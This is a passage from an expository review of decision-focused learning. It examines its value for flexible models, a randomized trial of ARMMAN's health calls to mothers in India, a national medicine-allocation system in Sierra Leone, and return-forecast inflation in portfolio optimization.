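The near-tie condition is fairly mild. For example, it holds with α = 1 if the true relationship is linear and the distribution of the features isn't extremely concentrated anywhere. Decision-focused learning also needs exact ties to have zero probability. The assumption of a correct model is much harder to meet, and Hu and colleagues call a perfectly specified parametric model unrealistic. If the model is wrong, only training on decisions is guaranteed to get close to the best policy that the model family can produce. Their theorem concerns the decision loss itself, which is usually too hard to minimize in practice, so it doesn't directly cover SPO+ or other surrogates.

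### Do large models make decision training unnecessary?

If misspecification is the main reason to train on decisions, that reason might not apply to a flexible enough model. A large neural network can approximate almost any relationship, so it could be trained for accuracy instead, which is faster and produces forecasts that people can reuse.

Hu and colleagues tested this on the grid with 50 to 1,000 training cases, comparing least squares with SPO+ for three kinds of model. Least squares did better with a correct model, which contained all the necessary powers and products of the features. SPO+ did better with a linear model, which was wrong, although its regret remained fairly high. Least squares also did better with a kernel model, which can fit smooth curves of almost any shape, and its regret was only slightly higher than with the correct model. Training the kernel model on SPO+ took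 so much computation that Hu and colleagues used an approximate method above 500 cases, which may account for some of SPO+'s higher regret with that model.

The seven-problem benchmark provides little evidence about flexible models, because five of its problems use linear ones. Mandi and colleagues chose a simple model for the grid problem to test the methods when forecasts are imperfect. A linear model that predicts electricity prices from eight features is almost certainly misspecified too, so it isn't surprising that decision-focused learning often did better on the scheduling and knapsack problems.

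The Warcraft maps are the main evidence against the argument. The cost of a square depends on terrain that is visible in the image, so a convolutional network should be able to learn it well, but two-stage training still did much worse than every decision-focused method. This is probably because even a flexible network makes some errors after limited training, and training on decisions can move those errors to places where they don't affect the path. But the test used only one network design, trained for accuracy in one way. A network that forecast the terrain costs better might have closed much of the gap.

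The theorems don't settle the question. The assumptions in the basic version of the 2023 theorem imply that the model has no more parameters than there are decision variables. Large networks have far more, and many different parameter settings produce the same forecasts.

A bigger network also can't help if the optimizer accepts only a limited kind of forecast. The power-plant network was already flexible, but accurate forecasts of the mean couldn't make up for the fixed variance built into the optimizer. Similarly, if a cost is price times demand and the two tend to rise together, multiplying an accurate average price by an accurate average demand underestimates the average cost. For nonlinear costs in general, Hu and colleagues think training directly on decisions could be more practical than learning a whole distribution.

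Flexible models need more data as well. Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct model with many parameters can have such high variance in small samples that a simpler, wrong model does better. Using the simpler model would bring back the misspecification that gives decision-focused learning its advantage. But very small samples can cancel this advantage, as they did for the shop with 10 days of data. In a delivery-routing study with fewer than 200 training cases, some of the researchers behind the benchmark found no benefit from decision-focused learning and blamed the lack of data.

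Noisy outcomes are not enough to make decision-focused learning better than two-stage training if the model is correctly specified. On the grid at degree 1, random noise moved every cost by up to 50% in either direction, and two-stage training still had the lowest regret because the linear model was correct. Mandi and colleagues nonetheless recommend decision-focused learning whenever outcomes are noisy or the model is uncertain, and they expect it to do better in most real problems for that reason. Noise also makes estimates less precise, so it takes more data before any advantage of decision-focused learning shows.

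## A field trial of health calls to mothers in India

The benchmark used stored or simulated data, so nobody acted on its forecasts. In 2022, researchers tested decision-focused learning in a randomized trial with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that works on maternal and child health. ARMMAN's mMitra phone service sends weekly voice messages to pregnant women and to mothers until their child is one year old. The messages last a minute or two and give health advice suited to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the mothers live below the World Bank's poverty line.

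About 22% of mothers stop listening within three months of enrolling, according to *Decisions and Deployment*, a retrospective on the project (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them and answer questions, but they only have time to call a small share each week, so ARMMAN has to choose whom to call.

### Mothers as restless bandits

The researchers modelled this choice as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can pull only a few arms at a time. Each mother is an arm, and pulling it means calling her. The bandit is "restless" because a mother's listening can change from week to week even if nobody calls her.

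A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. In the model, whether she is engaged next week depends only on whether she is engaged this week and whether she gets a call. Each mother therefore has four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of these two conditions. The return of a calling policy is the number of engaged mothers each week, added up over all weeks, with later weeks counting slightly less.

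This is a sequential problem, because a call this week also affects the weeks after it. Finding the best policy exactly is impractical, since even 30 mothers have about a billion possible combinations of states. Researchers instead use the Whittle index, a score that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Suppose ARMMAN received a bonus for every week in which it did not call a particular mother. With no bonus, it should call her if a call helps at all, and with a large enough bonus it should not. The Whittle index is the smallest bonus λ at which the two choices are equally good:

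Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call)

Here s is the mother's current state, and Q_λ(s, a) is the return from taking action a now and making the best choices afterwards. If the health workers can make K calls, they call the K mothers with the highest indices.

For example, suppose four mothers are not engaged this week, each week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a call has no effect on a mother who is already engaged.

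| Mother | Chance of becoming engaged, no call | Chance with a call | Chance of staying engaged | Value of an engaged week | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 50% | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 80% | 1.82 | 0.49 |
| C | 30% | 60% | 40% | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| D | 80% | 85% | 90% | 1.10 | 0.05 |

The index for mother B takes two steps:

1. Find the value V of an engaged week. It counts one point, and it also raises her chance of being engaged the week after from 30% to 80%. So V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, which gives V = 1.82. (The bonus cancels, because at the index it is just as good never to call her, and she then brings the same bonus in both states.)
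2. Multiply this by what a call adds. It raises her chance of being engaged next week by 30 percentage points, so the index is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.82 = 0.49.

The first call should go to Mother B. Mother A is the least likely to listen, but a call hardly changes that. Mother C responds to a call as strongly as B does, but she soon stops listening again.

The index also shows why accurate forecasts can lead to calls to the wrong mothers. Suppose a model forecasts B's chances of becoming engaged as 50% without a call and 80% with one. Both are 20 points too high, but their difference is right, and B still comes first with an index of 0.37. Forecasts of 40% and 50% are each only 10 points off, but the difference between them is a third of the true effect of a call. B's index falls to 0.14, and C gets the call instead.

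### Two ways to train the forecasts

ARMMAN doesn't know these probabilities, so a model has to forecast them from what mothers report when they enrol, such as their age, income, education and stage of pregnancy. *Case Study*, the paper on the trial, describes a small neural network with one output for each of the four probabilities. Verma, Mate and colleagues trained the network in two ways, both times on five weeks of records from 19,000 mothers.

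Two-stage training fits the forecasts to past behaviour by maximum likelihood. For example, if a mother became engaged without a call, training raises the forecast probability that similar mothers will do the same. But the records contain few calls. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 80% of mothers in three earlier ARMMAN studies never received one. The likelihood therefore depends mostly on how mothers behave without calls, while the index depends on how much a call changes that behaviour.

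Decision-focused training instead maximizes the estimated return of the calling policy. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed the method, which repeats five steps:

1. The network forecasts the four probabilities for each mother.
2. The program computes the Whittle indices from them.
3. It converts the indices into a probability of calling each mother.
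4. It estimates from past records what return this policy would have had.
5. It adjusts the network to raise that estimate.

The last step needs the slope of the return with respect to the network's parameters. As with the power plants, this is a product of several slopes, two of which are hard to compute. The first involves choosing the K highest indices, which is a discrete decision, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a "soft" selection, in which a mother's probability of getting a call rises gradually with her index. The second involves the index itself, which programs usually find by trying different bonuses. Wang and colleagues instead use the fact that calling and not calling are equally good when the bonus equals the index. This gives linear equations that link the index to the forecast probabilities and that the program can differentiate.

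In the example, raising B's forecast chance with a call from 60% to 61% raises her index by about 0.016, while raising her chance without a call from 30% to 31% lowers it by about 0.024. Training can use these slopes to move a mother up or down the list.

A mother's index depends only on her own probabilities, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of mothers. Earlier decision-focused methods for sequential problems treated all the mothers as one problem and failed to run with 30 mothers.

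### Estimating a policy's return from old records

The fourth step is hard because the records were collected under a different policy. They show what happened to the mothers health workers called at the time, but the new policy would call different mothers. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do using data gathered under another.

Wang and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that agree with the new policy. Suppose each mother used to have a 3% chance of getting a call each week, and a particular mother would have a 60% chance under the new policy. If the records show that she got a call, her outcome gets a weight of 0.6/0.03 = 20. If they show no call, the weight is 0.4/0.97, or about 0.4. The weights for successive weeks multiply, so a few mothers can dominate the estimate. Wang and colleagues divide by the average weight,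 which makes the estimate steadier, but the estimate still relies on the few mothers who got calls.

This is a particular risk in training, because the program searches for the policy with the highest estimate. If a few mothers of a certain age happened to listen more after a call, the network can learn to favour everyone of that age. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* warns that off-policy estimates are often unstable with little data and need a lot of tuning.

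Importance sampling also requires the old policy's call probabilities. The records that Wang and colleagues used came from a group in which health workers had called mothers in order of registration date. Treating that order as random is safe only if it is unrelated to how mothers respond to calls. Running the new policy in a simulator built from the records gives less noisy estimates, but requires assumptions about the effects of calls that are missing from the records.

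Wang and colleagues tested their method on groups of 639 mothers from these records, with 18 calls a week for seven weeks. They estimated by importance sampling that, compared with no calls, mothers would listen to about 15 more messages with two-stage training and about 50 more with decision-focused training. Two-stage training did no better than calling at random. The model had not seen these mothers in training, but the test scored it with the same kind of estimate that training had maximized. A field trial avoids this problem because health workers make the calls and ARMMAN records what happens.

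### The trial and its results

The trial included 9,000 mothers who had registered between April and June 2022. The researchers divided them into three groups of 3,000 with similar backgrounds and similar listening at the start. In one group, health workers called the mothers with the highest indices from the model trained with the decision-focused method. In another, they used indices from the model trained with the two-stage method. Each of these groups received 300 calls a week for six weeks, with at most one call per mother. The control group received only the automated messages. The researchers followed all three groups for another four weeks.

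The trial measured results in engagement drops. A mother engaged at the start adds one drop for each later week she is not engaged, and a mother not engaged at the start subtracts one for each later week she is. A drop is therefore a lost week of listening, not a mother who left the program. The control group had 1,765 drops, or about 0.6 per mother.

| Group | Drops prevented, compared with control | Share of the control group's drops | p-value against control |
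|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the calls had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By this standard, the calls had a significant effect with decision-focused training but not with two-stage training.

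In the trial paper, the decision-focused group prevented 560 drops and the two-stage group 181, both relative to the control group, so the gap between the two methods is 379. The trial's regression results agree, with benefits of 0.19 and 0.06 drops per mother, or roughly 560 and 181 for 3,000 mothers. The 2026 retrospective by Verma and colleagues is easy to misread on this point because it describes the decision-focused group as having prevented 560 more drops compared to the two-stage group, which prevented only 181.

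The trial is better evidence that the decision-focused calls worked than that they worked better than the two-stage calls. One method's result was significant and the other's was not, but that doesn't mean the difference between them is significant. *Case Study* gives no p-value for a direct comparison of the two methods' drops. A rough calculation from the published figures, assuming that results varied equally in all groups, gives a p-value of about 0.13.

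The researchers compared the two methods directly on how mothers' listening changed in the two weeks after a call. Mothers in the decision-focused group listened to each message for an average of 17 seconds longer than before the call, compared with 7 seconds in the two-stage group. This difference was statistically significant, as were the differences on three related measures. But the two methods selected different mothers to call. If one method tended to choose mothers who had just listened unusually little for a week, those mothers would probably have listened more afterward even without a call.

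### Reanalysis and earlier studies

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, in *Evaluating Index-based Treatment Allocation in Underresourced Communities*, pointed out a problem with the original significance tests, which assume that each person's result is independent of the others'. But when health workers call the 300 mothers with the highest indices, whether one mother gets a call depends on the indices of the others. Boehmer and colleagues proved that comparing whole groups is still valid in large samples, at least when all the calls happen at once. This comparison is noisy, however, because it includes mothers who received no call.

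They therefore compared the mothers who received calls with mothers in the control group whom the same policy would have chosen. The average benefit of all the decision-focused calls was of borderline significance, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval close to zero. For mothers called in the early weeks, the benefit was clearly significant, and it seemed to last when the researchers extended the follow-up from 10 weeks to 25. Two-stage calls in the first weeks also had a significant benefit after the researchers adjusted for differences in the mothers' backgrounds.

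The early weeks matter because each treated group received 1,800 calls, enough for 60% of its mothers. If two policies each choose 60% of the same group of mothers, at least a third of their choices must be the same. The mothers with the highest indices get their calls first, so later calls go to mothers who are predicted to benefit less. A trial with fewer calls would have been a better test of which policy finds the mothers who benefit most from a call.

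Results also varied from one study to the next. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested a two-stage system on 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. The system reduced engagement drops by about 30%, while calling the same number of mothers in a fixed order had no significant effect. Two-stage training did about as well in 2021 as decision-focused training did in 2022, and decision-focused training might not repeat its 31% reduction in another year either.

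*Decision-Focused Evaluation* compares that study with two later ones that also used two-stage training. The average error of the forecast probabilities was 0.33 in April 2021, 0.40 in January 2022 and 0.30 in May 2022. The forecasts were most accurate in May 2022, but the calls prevented fewer drops than in April 2021. The benefit was not significant in either later study. Three studies with different mothers and numbers of calls can't establish a general pattern, but they show that lower average error doesn't guarantee better calls.

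### What happened to the forecasts

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated the mothers' true probabilities and the resulting indices from the mothers' recorded behaviour. They then checked both models against these estimates.

| Measure | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all mothers | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, mothers with the highest true indices | 0.35 | 0.37 |
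| Negative log-likelihood, all mothers (lower is better) | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Negative log-likelihood, mothers with the highest true indices | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of the model's top-ranked mothers who belonged there | 41% | 22% |

Decision-focused training made the forecasts worse for mothers in general but slightly better for those who would benefit most from a call. It also nearly doubled the share of correct choices at the top of the list. But the "true" values are themselves rough, because no mother received more than one call, so each mother's record gives little evidence of how calls affect her.

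The log-likelihood for all mothers is poor. If the figure is an average per week using natural logarithms, as its size suggests, a model that gave every outcome a 50% chance would score 0.69, which is better than the decision-focused forecasts did at predicting whether a mother would listen. A health worker therefore can't rely on these forecasts as a mother's actual chances of listening, which is one reason to ask whether such a model still makes predictions.

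Decision-focused training also split the indices into two clusters, one high and one low, whereas two-stage training produced a single cluster. Verma and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused model had learned a boundary between mothers to call and mothers not to call. If so, the gap between two mothers' indices may be a poor measure of how much more a call would help one than the other.

In the earlier test on past records, Wang and colleagues found that 2.8% of the mothers selected with decision-focused training had already given birth, compared with 13% for two-stage training. The pregnant women selected with decision-focused training also tended to be at an earlier stage. Income did not differ significantly, and 94% of the mothers selected by either method were below the poverty line.

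### From listening to health

ARMMAN adopted the decision-focused version as part of a system called SAHELI (Hindi for "female friend"), which had been in use since April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers. Listening to messages is only useful if it improves health, so a later study looked at what mothers knew and did.

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 34,453 mothers from three monthly enrollment cohorts into a treated group and a control group. A decision-focused model selected about 35% of the active mothers in the treated group for a single call. It also selected mothers in the control group, but they didn't receive calls. Months later, interviewers who did not know which group each mother was in asked the selected mothers in both groups about their health and their babies. The retrospective reports 1,554 completed interviews, but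 the numbers in the study's table add up to 1,551.

The researchers highlighted three of the 23 questions, using results from the first two cohorts:

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

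Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three as significant, but 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 23 questions, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance, and none of the three would pass a standard correction for testing that many. The third cohort showed no significant difference, which the researchers attribute to its mothers already listening more, even without calls.

The birth-weight question is also hard to interpret. The researchers treat it as a test of whether mothers knew their baby's birth weight, but 99% in both groups said they knew it. An answer counted as correct only if the weight was at least 2.5, presumably in kilograms. A mother who knew her baby weighed 2.2 would have scored zero, so the result could reflect heavier babies instead of better-informed mothers.

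Another weakness is that the treated mothers in the survey had all answered the health worker's call, while the control group included mothers who might not have answered. The researchers matched mothers with similar Whittle indices to make the groups more comparable, but the index doesn't directly measure who answers the phone. All the mothers interviewed did answer the survey call, which should reduce the difference between the groups.

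Even if the health benefits are real, the study measured them by comparing calls with no calls. It had no two-stage group, so it can't show whether the training method made any difference.

### Other sequential problems

Before the work with ARMMAN, researchers had tested decision-focused learning on past records of tuberculosis patients, who have to take medicine daily for months, but had not run a field trial. They used it to plan which patients health workers should visit, and it improved results by about 15% over standard training.

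More recent methods cover sequential problems in general. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) rewrites such a problem as a linear program. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem where the next state depends only on the current state and action, as it does for each mother. The program's variables represent how often each combination of state and action will occur. The forecast probabilities are now part of the constraints, because they determine which plans are possible.

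Training can become biased if the loss simply counts the engaged weeks in the optimizer's plan. When a model overstates the chance that mothers stay engaged, the plan contains more engaged weeks than can really occur. The loss then rewards the model for being too optimistic, and its forecasts move away from the true probabilities. Zhao and colleagues add penalties for plans that are impossible under the true probabilities. They prove that forecasting the true probabilities then achieves the lowest possible loss, although other forecasts that lead to the same plan can achieve it too.

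The researchers tested several versions of decision-focused learning on ordering stock, crossing a grid beside a cliff and balancing a pole on a cart. The best versions had lower average regret than two-stage training on all three. The gain was modest for ordering stock but large for the pole, where regret fell from 45 to about 3. The fastest versions also needed much less computation than the earlier method of differentiating through the whole problem.

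The correction requires the true probabilities for every training case. ARMMAN has only a few weeks of listening records for each mother and usually no record of how she responds to a call, so it would have to estimate those probabilities before applying the correction.

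## A national rollout of medicine allocation in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency has too little medicine for all its clinics, just as ARMMAN has too few calls for all its mothers. Every three months the agency divides a fixed stock of each product, most of it donated, among more than a thousand public health facilities. Pregnant women and children under five get these products free. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026), which describes the new system, reports that about 42% of facilities' requests went unfilled, according to agency officials. Some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use, so a better division of the same stock could help.

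The difficulty is predicting what each clinic will need. The agency's old Excel tool used average consumption over the previous three months, which misses seasonal changes in diseases such as malaria. About 40% of each facility's monthly entries are also missing or unreliable. As with the DVDs, the records understate demand whenever stock runs out. The researchers excluded months with stockouts from the training data, which probably removed many of the months with the highest demand.

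### Dividing a fixed stock

For one medicine, let Dₙ be the uncertain demand at facility n, sₙ the stock it already has, and aₙ the amount the agency sends. The optimizer minimizes expected unmet demand,

E[Σ max(Dₙ − sₙ − aₙ, 0)]

where the shipments can't add up to more than the national stock. This is the newsvendor's shortage cost, with many shops sharing one supply and no charge for leftovers.

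As before, an extra pack reduces expected unmet demand more at a clinic that is more likely to run out. If the probability of running out is 30% at one clinic and 10% at another, moving a pack from the second to the first lowers expected unmet demand by about 0.2 packs. The best plan therefore equalizes the probability of running out across all the clinics that receive anything. To find this plan, the optimizer needs a distribution of demand for each clinic. In the deployed system, a random forest forecasts the mean, and the standard deviation comes from the clinic's own records.

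### Turning the decision loss into weights

Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, first tried existing decision-focused methods. A program that grows trees by decision cost had not finished after two days, and a method that solves the allocation problem at every training step completed only three passes through the data in several hours. Their own method needs the optimizer only once, to calculate a weight for each training example:

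1. Start from a first forecast and work out how unmet demand changes if one facility's forecast changes slightly. As with the power plants, this is a product of slopes: unmet demand with respect to the shipment, and the shipment with respect to the forecast. Call the product w. To first order, the decision loss is w times the forecast, plus a constant.
2. Minimizing a straight line would push the forecast up or down without limit. Replace it with |w| times the absolute difference between the forecast and actual demand, which is lowest when the forecast is right.
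3. Retrain an ordinary random forest with |w| as the weight on each example. In practice, the researchers use squared error instead of absolute error because it is faster.

The deployed version weights training examples more simply. The program trains a forest for accuracy, runs the optimizer on its forecasts, and checks which facilities would run short. Examples where a facility would run short get a weight of 1 + c, where c is a constant, and the others get c.

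For example, suppose clinic A has 200 packs in stock and a demand of 40, while clinic B has 20 packs and a demand of 100. The model's inputs don't distinguish the two clinics, so it makes the same forecast for both. Suppose the optimizer treats that forecast as certain and has enough stock to meet the forecast demand. Training for accuracy gives a forecast of 70, so A receives nothing and B receives 50, which leaves B 30 packs short.

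With c = 0.1, A's weight is 0.1 and B's is 1.1, so the new forecast is (0.1 × 40 + 1.1 × 100)/1.2 = 95. B now receives 75 packs and is only 5 short. The forecast for A is more than twice its demand, but this doesn't affect A's shipment, which is zero for any forecast up to 200.

The weights help here because the model can't distinguish the clinics. If it could, it would forecast 40 and 100 whatever the weights. Lawless and Zhou (2022), in *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret*, tested a similar method on the five-by-five grid, weighting each squared error by the regret of a first model. This lowered the regret of misspecified linear models by 30% to 60%, but usually made little difference for random forests, the kind of model Sierra Leone uses.

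Fixed weights also cannot adjust when changes in the forecasts change which errors matter most. For this reason, *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) argues for following the decision loss throughout training. Reweighting can also make training more robust to corrupted records, as in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), which uses a signal from the optimizer.

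### When the weights depend on the outcome

Whether a clinic runs short depends on its actual demand, so the weight on an example depends on the number the model is meant to forecast. This caused no trouble in the example of A and B because demand was certain. Suppose instead that a clinic has 110 packs after the shipment and that, for the same model inputs, its demand is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140. It runs short when demand is 120 or 140, so those cases get a weight of 1.1 and the others get 0.1.

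The ordinary mean and median are both 100. With weighted absolute error, the best forecast is the weighted median, 120, which has half of the total weight on either side. With weighted squared error, the best forecast is the weighted mean, 124. More data or a more flexible model would not bring the weighted mean to 100. A larger c would bring it closer, to about 109 with c = 1.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the same effect in the scoring of forecasts. They simulated an ideal forecast and an "extremist" one that always added 2.5 to it. The ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 over all cases, against 6.96 for the extremist. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Weighting high outcomes heavily is a milder version of scoring only those cases. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme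 events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) proposes scores that emphasize extremes but still reward an honest forecast of the requested quantity.

Lawless and Zhou write that their weighting leaves the best possible forecast unchanged as long as some of the unweighted loss remains. That is true if the weights depend only on the features, but theirs also depend on the actual costs, so the weighting can change the best possible forecast when costs are noisy. Shah and colleagues removed this kind of bias from their learned losses by giving cases with the same features the same weight.

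An upward bias in the forecasts doesn't necessarily worsen the allocation. If every clinic's forecast were 20 packs too high, the optimizer would divide a scarce stock in the same way, as long as every clinic was due to receive some. The division changes when some forecasts are more biased than others, and the bias is likely to be larger where demand is more variable. Clinics with variable demand may need a larger reserve, but the optimizer already allows for each clinic's variability, so it could count the same uncertainty twice.

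It is unclear how far the real forecasts are biased upward or downward. Leaving out months with stockouts probably lowers them, while the weights raise them. The data released with the 2026 paper include the system's allocations but not its demand forecasts, so outsiders can't check directly. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Using Machine Learning to Distribute Aid in Sierra Leone with Angel Chung*, Chung said the team would "prioritize higher predictions for facilities facing shortages". This could mean deliberately raising those forecasts or just giving them priority in training.

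### Tests on past data

The 2022 paper tested the method on eight essential medicines at 1,040 facilities, training on the earlier months of data and testing on the last. The reweighted forest left less unmet demand than two-stage training for all eight medicines, by about tenfold in several cases. Average unmet demand was 1.3% of total demand, compared with 15% for the spreadsheet. A single month is a short test, and the advantage over two-stage training was smaller in two groups of ten facilities that the researchers examined separately: 13% against 18% where allocations were high, and 11% against 17% where they were low.

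Before the rollout, the researchers ran a broader comparison in which supplies were unusually scarce. The table rescales their results so that unmet demand under the spreadsheet is 100. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Method | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Existing spreadsheet | 100 |
| Trees grown by decision cost | 25 |
| Three-month average, then optimize | 17 |
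| Separate demand distribution for each facility and product, then optimize | 11 |
| Shares in proportion to the number of women and children | 2.7 |
| Accuracy-trained forest, then optimize | 2.1 |
| Reweighted forest, then optimize | 2.0 |

Decision-focused training lowered unmet demand by only 5% compared with the same system trained for accuracy. Almost all of the improvement over the spreadsheet came from other changes, and a simple rule based on population achieved most of that improvement. The trees grown for decision quality did badly, probably because that method couldn't pool data across facilities.

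The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the tenfold differences in the earlier paper. One possible reason is that the later forest was also trained on population estimates, which may have left fewer errors for the weights to correct. The 5% figure is the better guide to the deployed system, and it is consistent with Lawless and Zhou's finding that reweighting has little effect on random forests.

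### The pilot and national use

According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, a pilot in five districts raised consumption of the allocated products by 19%. The increase was 32% at facilities that served poorer, more remote populations and often ran out of stock. The government then extended the system nationwide. It now supports decisions on more than 70 products, and its servers cost $30 a month.

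The government chose the five districts at random from 16, and the system made its first allocations there in the second quarter of 2023. The researchers compared 312 facilities in these districts with 746 elsewhere, weighted so that their earlier trends matched. The published estimate and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.01. With only five districts, a local event could have affected the result, but a second comparison, using products that the agency still allocated in the old way, showed a similar increase of 18%. The study covered 36 products, about half the number the university reports for current use.

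The 32% increase applies to facilities that had run out of a product at least once since 2020, which were about three-quarters of the sample. At rural facilities, the increase was 16% or 19%, depending on the definition of rural. It was 36% at hospitals and larger health centres. The 10% increase at smaller health posts was not statistically significant.

The researchers measured consumption instead of unmet demand because nobody records the patients whom clinics turn away. Higher consumption means less unmet demand if demand stays the same and clinics don't hand out medicine that patients don't need. The researchers found no evidence that clinics handed out unneeded medicine, and the gain was still 16% after a cautious allowance for changes in how clinics dispense medicine.

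The pilot can't isolate the effect of decision-focused training, because the new system differed from the spreadsheet in many other ways. It checked records for errors, shared information across facilities and products, used population estimates and replaced the spreadsheet's allocation rules with an optimizer. It also planned shipments directly to each facility instead of first dividing the stock among districts. No district used the same system with a forest trained for accuracy, whereas the trial in India had a separate group for each training method. The 19% is therefore evidence for the system as a whole, and the test on past data suggests that the training loss contributed only a small part of it.

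### What officials need in order to override

Central and district officials can change any allocation, for example because they may know about a late delivery or want a larger reserve of some product. In *Behind the Paper*, the project's first author recalls finding on field visits that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, problems that consumption records may not show in time. Penn Today reports that officials had worried they would be held responsible if they used the tool and something went wrong.

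In the pilot, officials rarely departed from the recommendations, and the overlap between recommended and actual allocations ranged from 89% to 100% across the five districts. Under the old spreadsheet, district pharmacists often made large changes because they thought its estimates were wrong. The high agreement may mean the new recommendations were good, but it could also mean officials had little basis for questioning them.

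Chung and colleagues estimate that consumption rose by 37% where officials followed the system, and conclude that following it was generally beneficial. But the estimate compares districts with and without the system, so it doesn't show whether officials improved or worsened the allocations they changed.

Officials find it harder to override a forecast that is biased upward. If an official sees the forecast of 124 packs for the clinic whose average demand is 100 and adds a 20% reserve, they would plan for 149 packs instead of 120, and the extra 29 would come from other clinics. Another official, who knows that the clinic usually needs about 100, might take the 124 as a sign of an outbreak or dismiss it as a mistake. Both need to know whether the forecast estimates average demand or already includes a margin.

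Officials also need to know how a change would affect other clinics. Suppose every clinic that receives the medicine has a 20% chance of running out, and an official hears of an outbreak that will certainly exhaust one clinic's supply. Sending that clinic 20 more packs, taken in small amounts from many others, would meet about 20 more requests there and leave about 4 more unmet elsewhere. The official can make this comparison only if the system shows each clinic's chance of running out. The national health database records stockouts, so officials could also check whether clinics run out as often as the system predicts.

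The method already trains a forest for accuracy to calculate the weights, so the system could show that forest's demand forecast beside each recommended allocation with almost no extra work. Officials could then compare their own knowledge with an estimate of demand, and a large gap between this forecast and the weighted forest's would show them where the weights had made a difference.

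## Inflated return forecasts in stock portfolios

Investors need to know whether a return forecast estimates the average or already includes a margin, just as an official in Sierra Leone does with a demand forecast. In finance, the idea of training on decisions goes back at least to *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1997), which proposed training a neural network on the profit a portfolio makes instead of on the error of the network's return forecasts.

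Bengio tested this on 35 Canadian stocks and cash. Each month, a small network scored every stock based on economic indicators, the company's profitability and past price changes. A trading module turned the scores into trades, each costing 1%. Over six years of test data, buying all the stocks equally and holding them earned 6.8% a year. The network trained on squared error earned 9.7%, and the one trained on profit earned 14.2%. Part of the gap between the two networks may come from the trading module, because training on profit also tuned its settings, while the squared-error forecasts went through trading rules with hand-picked thresholds.

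Bengio called the network's output "desirability" so that readers would not mistake it for an expected return. Later papers usually call the same kind of number a predicted return.

### How the optimizer ranks assets

Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, studied portfolios that use return forecasts trained with SPO+. Their optimizer chooses w, the share of the money in each asset, to maximize

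r̂′w − λw′Σw − κ‖w − w₀‖₁

r̂ lists the predicted returns, and the covariance matrix Σ measures how much the returns vary and how much they move together. The risk aversion λ sets how heavily risk counts. The last term is the trading cost, which is κ times the total change from the previous portfolio w₀. The shares must add up to 1, and none can be negative.

The KKT conditions, which also gave the slopes in the power-plant problem, assign each asset a score:

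r̂ᵢ − 2λ(Σw)ᵢ − κsᵢ

The second term is how much risk a little more of asset i would add to the portfolio. In the third term, sᵢ is 1 if the investor buys the asset, −1 if they sell it, and between −1 and 1 if they do neither. In the best portfolio, all the assets held have the same score, and no other asset has a higher one.

For example, suppose two assets have uncorrelated returns, each with a standard deviation of 5% a month. An investor who considers only expected return puts all the money into the second asset, whether the forecasts are 1% and 2% or 10% and 20%. With a risk aversion of 10, the investor puts 40% into the first asset and 60% into the second under the smaller forecasts, but still puts everything into the second under the larger ones.

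Suppose each purchase and sale also costs 0.5% and the investor starts with half the money in each asset. Moving money from one to the other then costs one percentage point, which cancels the gap between forecasts of 1% and 2%, so the investor doesn't trade. With forecasts of 10% and 20%, the investor moves everything into the asset with the higher forecast. Inflated forecasts can therefore override both the risk penalty and the trading cost.

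### Decisions as a ranking problem

Wang and Hasuike connect these scores to "learning to rank", the methods that train search engines to put the most relevant results first. In *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank* (2021), Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues treat the permitted actions as the items to rank. A forecast gives every action a predicted cost, which determines its rank. Regret is zero as long as the truly best action ranks first.

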